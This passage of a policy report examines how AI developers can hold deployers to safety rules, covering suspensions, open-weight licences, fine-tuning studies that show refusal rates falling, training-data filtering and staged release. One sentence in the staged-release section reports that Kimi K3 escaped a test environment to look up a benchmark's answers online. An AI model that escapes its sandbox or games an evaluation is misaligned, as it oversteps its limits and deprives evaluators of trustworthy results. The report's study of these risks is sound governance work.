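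This works only if the deployer's software will accept the restriction, so the contract should require a safe mode from the start. It should also entitle customers whose product stops working to a refund and a download of anything they need, such as a pupil's work. When the developer suspends a reseller, it can offer the reseller's compliant customers direct accounts.

Some products should be shut down at once, even if no replacement is ready. If an AI tutor encourages children to hurt themselves, leaving it running for a month-long transition would do more harm than interrupting the school term.

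### Letting the deployer answer

A suspension can ruin a small company, and many products that fail a first 50-prompt test may be compliant. The developer should therefore suspend a deployer only after a second test confirms the violation, or after someone has read a reply so dangerous that waiting would be reckless.

The FCC also asks for more evidence as the consequences grow. A carrier facing a proposed fine can present evidence before the FCC decides whether to impose it. The FCC can suspend a company in an emergency before giving it a chance to respond, but it must give the company that chance before banning it. Under the older rules, Q Link had 30 days to contest its suspension and the FCC had 90 days to rule on any challenge. A toymaker suspended in November could lose its Christmas season waiting that long, so a developer should aim to decide appeals within a few days.

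The deployer needs to know which rule it broke and see the conversations in which it did so. The developer can withhold its other test prompts to reuse them later. If the developer does not store the product's conversations, the deployer will need its own logs to defend itself. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal.

A developer can also cut off a company for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf said that Anthropic had withdrawn most of its direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Deployers will more easily trust a safety suspension if the contract separates it from commercial cut-offs. The contract could require 90 days' notice for a commercial cut-off and allow immediate suspension only when the developer names the safety rule and an outside arbitrator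 can review the evidence.

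## Models that anyone can download and change

Anthropic was able to withdraw most of Windsurf's access to Claude because Anthropic and its cloud partners control the machines that run the model. It could not have done this to a company that had downloaded the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no list of the companies using them and cannot inspect their traffic or close their accounts.

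*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists three tools that a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights: checking who its customers are, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how companies deploy it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weights GLM models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this loss of control.

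| Step | What the developer loses | What someone can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | The customer list | A hosting site can ask people who they are before they download |
| Safety settings | Control of the filter and system instructions | A cloud company that runs the model can add a filter |
| Covert tests | An account to suspend when a product fails | Anyone can buy the product and test it |
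| Usage records | All traffic | A cloud company can look for signs of abuse |
| Data checks | Most of its power to demand records | Testers can plant accounts, and regulators can investigate |
| Penalties | The power to cut off the deployer | The developer can sue under the licence, shops can drop the product, and regulators can fine the seller |

Open release weakens testing less than it weakens other ways of holding companies to account. Checking whether a company runs the model it names even becomes easier, because anyone can download the original for comparison. Moonshot already publishes tests for companies that host its Kimi models.

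### Licence terms that disappear along the way

The developer's main legal tool is the licence that comes with the weights. Suppose a licence forbids sexual content for minors and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same terms. A hobbyist retrains the model to tell bedtime stories and uploads the new version. A toymaker then uses that version in a talking bear. The toymaker will probably see the original terms only if the hobbyist included them.

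In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often terms carry over from datasets to models and from models to software. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, a website where people share both. They then searched GitHub, where programmers publish software, for projects that used any of 9,112 popular models, and found 136,375.

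In 35.5% of cases where a project used a model, the project's licence dropped restrictions that the model's licence imposed. Projects were least likely to keep licences written specifically for AI, which often limit how people may use a model. Only 0.4% of projects using models with such licences kept that type of licence.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the definition of a conflict. It falls to 3.2% under the European Commission's compatibility rules and to 1.1% under an earlier study's rules. Jewitt and colleagues added a rule that software using a model with an AI-specific licence must carry the model's original terms. Projects that replaced those terms with a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, account for 84.9% of the conflicts. If those conflicts were not counted, the rate would be about 5%.

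Many of these projects probably contain only code that downloads the model from Hugging Face, where the original licence is still posted. The study therefore shows how often the software omits the licence terms, but provides little evidence of how often anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose. Still, a toymaker that read only the project's licence could easily conclude that no restrictions applied.

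Most of the licence conflicts look avoidable, since in 86.4% of them the project could have chosen a licence compatible with the model's. Projects may be able to fix the rest only by choosing another model.

### Usage policies that never reached the deployer

Some developers never attach restrictions to their models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all (99.6%) had a *model card*, a page that describes the model, and 85% named a licence, but only 21.2% had a usage policy.

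About three-quarters of the model cards mentioned safety, but the share that describe an actual risk is probably lower, because the researchers searched for keywords and included ordinary words such as "capabilities" and "environment". Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

A developer's usage policy can conflict with its licence, as it does for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for these models on its website, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Most Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone broad rights to use, change and pass on the work. A toymaker that has never seen the policy could therefore break it while complying with the licence.

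Alibaba would struggle to enforce that policy. US courts are generally reluctant to hold people to terms they neither accepted nor had good reason to know about. Even a restriction written into the licence may be hard to enforce. These licences rest mainly on copyright, and Chae and colleagues doubt that copyright covers model weights, which no human wrote.

They propose three changes. The first is a *safety card* for each model, which would list the other models and the data that shaped it, the safety training it received, and how it behaved in tests. For example, a developer would have to report that the model refused 95% of direct harmful requests, and describe the test, instead of warning that it "may generate harmful content". The second is a set of standard usage policies for developers to use. The third is a revised Apache licence that would include the policy as an attachment.

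The cards would help honest deployers most. The toymaker could learn that nobody had tested the bedtime-story model with children. But the hobbyist would fill in the card, and Chae and colleagues accept that developers may report selectively. Lifeline's compliance plans had the same weakness. A card is more useful if it includes the test prompts, because others can then repeat the test.

### Harmless training can weaken safety

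The hobbyist may have damaged the model's safety training without meaning to. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a leading model complied with more harmful requests after further training on ordinary, harmless instructions. One proposed explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the model's weights. Training for a new task changes those weights, and nothing in the new examples teaches the model to keep refusing. Researchers still dispute the details.

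In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer open models. They trained each on up to five kinds of harmless material and measured how often it refused harmful requests in seven standard tests. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused less often than before.

| Training material | Models | Change in average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 0 to −5.6 points |
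| Medicine | 2 | −15.7 and −23.8 points |
| Law | 2 | −28.4 and −35.9 points |
| General instructions | 4 | −26.4 to −44.2 points |
| Computer code | 4 | −0.3 to −64.5 points |

Training on the same kind of material affected different models very differently. Training on code barely affected one model but cut another's refusal rate for harmful requests from 78.1% to 13.6%. A deployer therefore can't rely on the results someone else got by training a different model on similar data.

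A company may not notice that further training has made a model less safe. In another experiment, Seth and colleagues trained a clinical assistant on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions hardly changed, but its refusal rate on one standard safety test fell from 87% to 57.5%. A quick repair that mixed in some of the original weights raised the rate to 72%.

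Standard safety tests can miss problems too. After being retrained on 1,035 loan decisions, one model scored only four percentage points lower on a general test of refusals. But on a fair lending test, 95.8% of its answers relied on characteristics such as sex or religion, up from 66.7% before retraining.

Models that people have published show smaller safety losses on average. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public models from Hugging Face. Eight relatives of a small Llama model scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. One of the eight was the original model before that training. Without it, the average loss is about 3 points, and one of the remaining seven became safer. The Qwen models they tested showed no average loss.

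A model can also remain safe after specialised training. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the model it came from, though three others were less safe.

A developer's safety tests therefore don't cover modified versions of its model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that no mechanism ensures that anyone tests those versions before people use them. The company that retrains a model is usually best placed to test it, even though EU rules rarely treat that company as the provider of a new model. It could run the same safety tests before and after retraining, and add some for its own product. The toymaker should test again, since it may not know what the hobbyist did to the model.

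### Companies that can still check

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can see what people upload. Chae and colleagues suggest that these sites ask downloaders to acknowledge a model's safety information, let users report misuse, and remove or restrict models that people repeatedly misuse. The sites could also run a short safety test on each modified model and show the result beside that of the model it was based on.

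Such a test could be cheap for small models. Schnabl and colleagues paid about 12 cents to generate 100,000 tokens with a small Llama model on a GPU, enough for 500 replies of 200 tokens each. At that price, generating 500 replies from each of a million small models would cost about $120,000. Grading the replies and testing larger models would add to the cost.

But a hosting site does not see how people use a model after downloading it, and a model it removes can reappear elsewhere. It also has to decide what to remove. Han and Takahashi's sample included models whose makers had deliberately weakened refusals. Safety researchers need some of these models, so a site might restrict access instead of deleting them.

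Cloud companies have more control over how a model is used when the model is large. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each, so holding them in memory takes at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few toymakers own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it or buy access from a company that already hosts the model. That company knows who its customers are and can require a filter in their contracts.

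This control is much weaker for small models. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 1.5 gigabytes in the same format and can run on a laptop. A talking toy bear does not need a leading model, so companies that sell to children may be among those that can most easily avoid the cloud.

App stores and shops could ask sellers to name the model and provide the safety test results for the exact version they use. A seller could lie, but the store or shop would then have a clear reason to remove the product.

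The law also applies to sellers, whether they rent a model or download one. Williams and colleagues note that European data protection law covers personal data used to retrain a model, and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for products with digital elements. Some legislation targets the model itself, such as a UK bill introduced in 2025 that would criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

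These rules work best against a company that regulators can find and penalize. An anonymous person who uploads a harmful model may be hard to find, and a toymaker abroad may ignore a US regulator until a shop refuses to sell its products or a customs officer blocks them.

### Removing dangerous material before release

A developer can depend less on deployers by removing dangerous material from the training data. The model is then less able to provide dangerous information, even if a deployer strips out its refusals.

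Filtering dangerous text out of training data can work well for specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained from the start on data filtered to remove text about biological hazards were more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models given the best existing safeguards after training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens. But Tse and colleagues warn that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool.

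Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by November 4, 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at attacking software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The ability came from security material in its general training data and from security tasks it practiced on later. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

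It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each model had three attempts to exploit real, recently disclosed software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for both versions and two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
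| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Attacking software presumably takes much of the same skill as writing and debugging it, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep doing well.

The cuts also came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably still had whatever K3 had learned about security. Filtering from the start, as in *Deep Ignorance*, might have removed more, but it would have meant training a new model of nearly 3 trillion parameters.

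The 81% figure may also understate what an attacker could get from the weights, because someone could train the model on the missing material. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to retrain their own models for harmful purposes before release, and to judge the risk by the most dangerous version they can produce.

Filtering a model's training data would do little to make an AI toy safe for children. A developer can remove specialised biology from the data, but a model that knew nothing about knives or matches would be useless for recipes and camping advice. Whether the model should discuss them depends on who is asking, and the toymaker, not the model's developer, knows who that is.

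### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a model through its own interface before publishing the weights. If outsiders find a serious problem during that time, the developer can still fix the model or withhold the weights.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot then published the weights as promised, under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

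Eleven days is a short time to examine a model that nobody can withdraw once others have downloaded it. Constantin reports that K3 came under scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then, anyone with enough storage could have downloaded a copy.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in more stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then the company opened access more widely, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A release that depends on test results is safer than one with a fixed date, because a developer that has promised a date will find it harder to act on a problem found late.

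### Restricting release or regulating use

People who want to restrict some releases argue that no later check can replace the developer's control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that the developer of a closed model can detect a customer who retrains it for harmful purposes and withdraw access, while the developer of an open model can do neither. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that open models cross borders and usually trail the leading closed ones by only several months. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK institute put the gap at four to seven months and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

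Supporters of open release would regulate what people do with models. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims, and that some safety research is impossible without them. Open models also give smaller companies an alternative to a few large suppliers. A school district can run one on its own computers without sending pupils' questions to anyone, and the developer can't cut off access in the middle of term. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot argues that open models also help security, because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

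For toys and homework tutors, the supporters have the better argument. The seller is an identifiable company with a product and money, so a regulator or shop can hold it responsible whichever model it uses. Banning open models to control toymakers would also take those models away from the school district, and toys could still behave badly, as Kumma did while running on a closed model.

The case for restriction is much stronger when the danger is an attack on a hospital's computers or help with a biological weapon. An attacker has no product that anyone could test or remove from an online shop. Punishment may come too late or never, so the decision to release the weights may be the last chance to prevent the harm.

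Even then, withholding one model may achieve little if people can download another that is just as capable. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it tested their knowledge of biological risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model, and that other open models did about as well. Similarly, DeepSeek's open model scored higher than the filtered Kimi on Moonshot's hacking test.

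But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up even when each looks acceptable. Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard becomes looser whenever a closed developer releases a model that is better at hacking. A fixed limit would avoid that, but somebody would have to set it. Government bodies in the UK and US have recognised restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, yet they have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.
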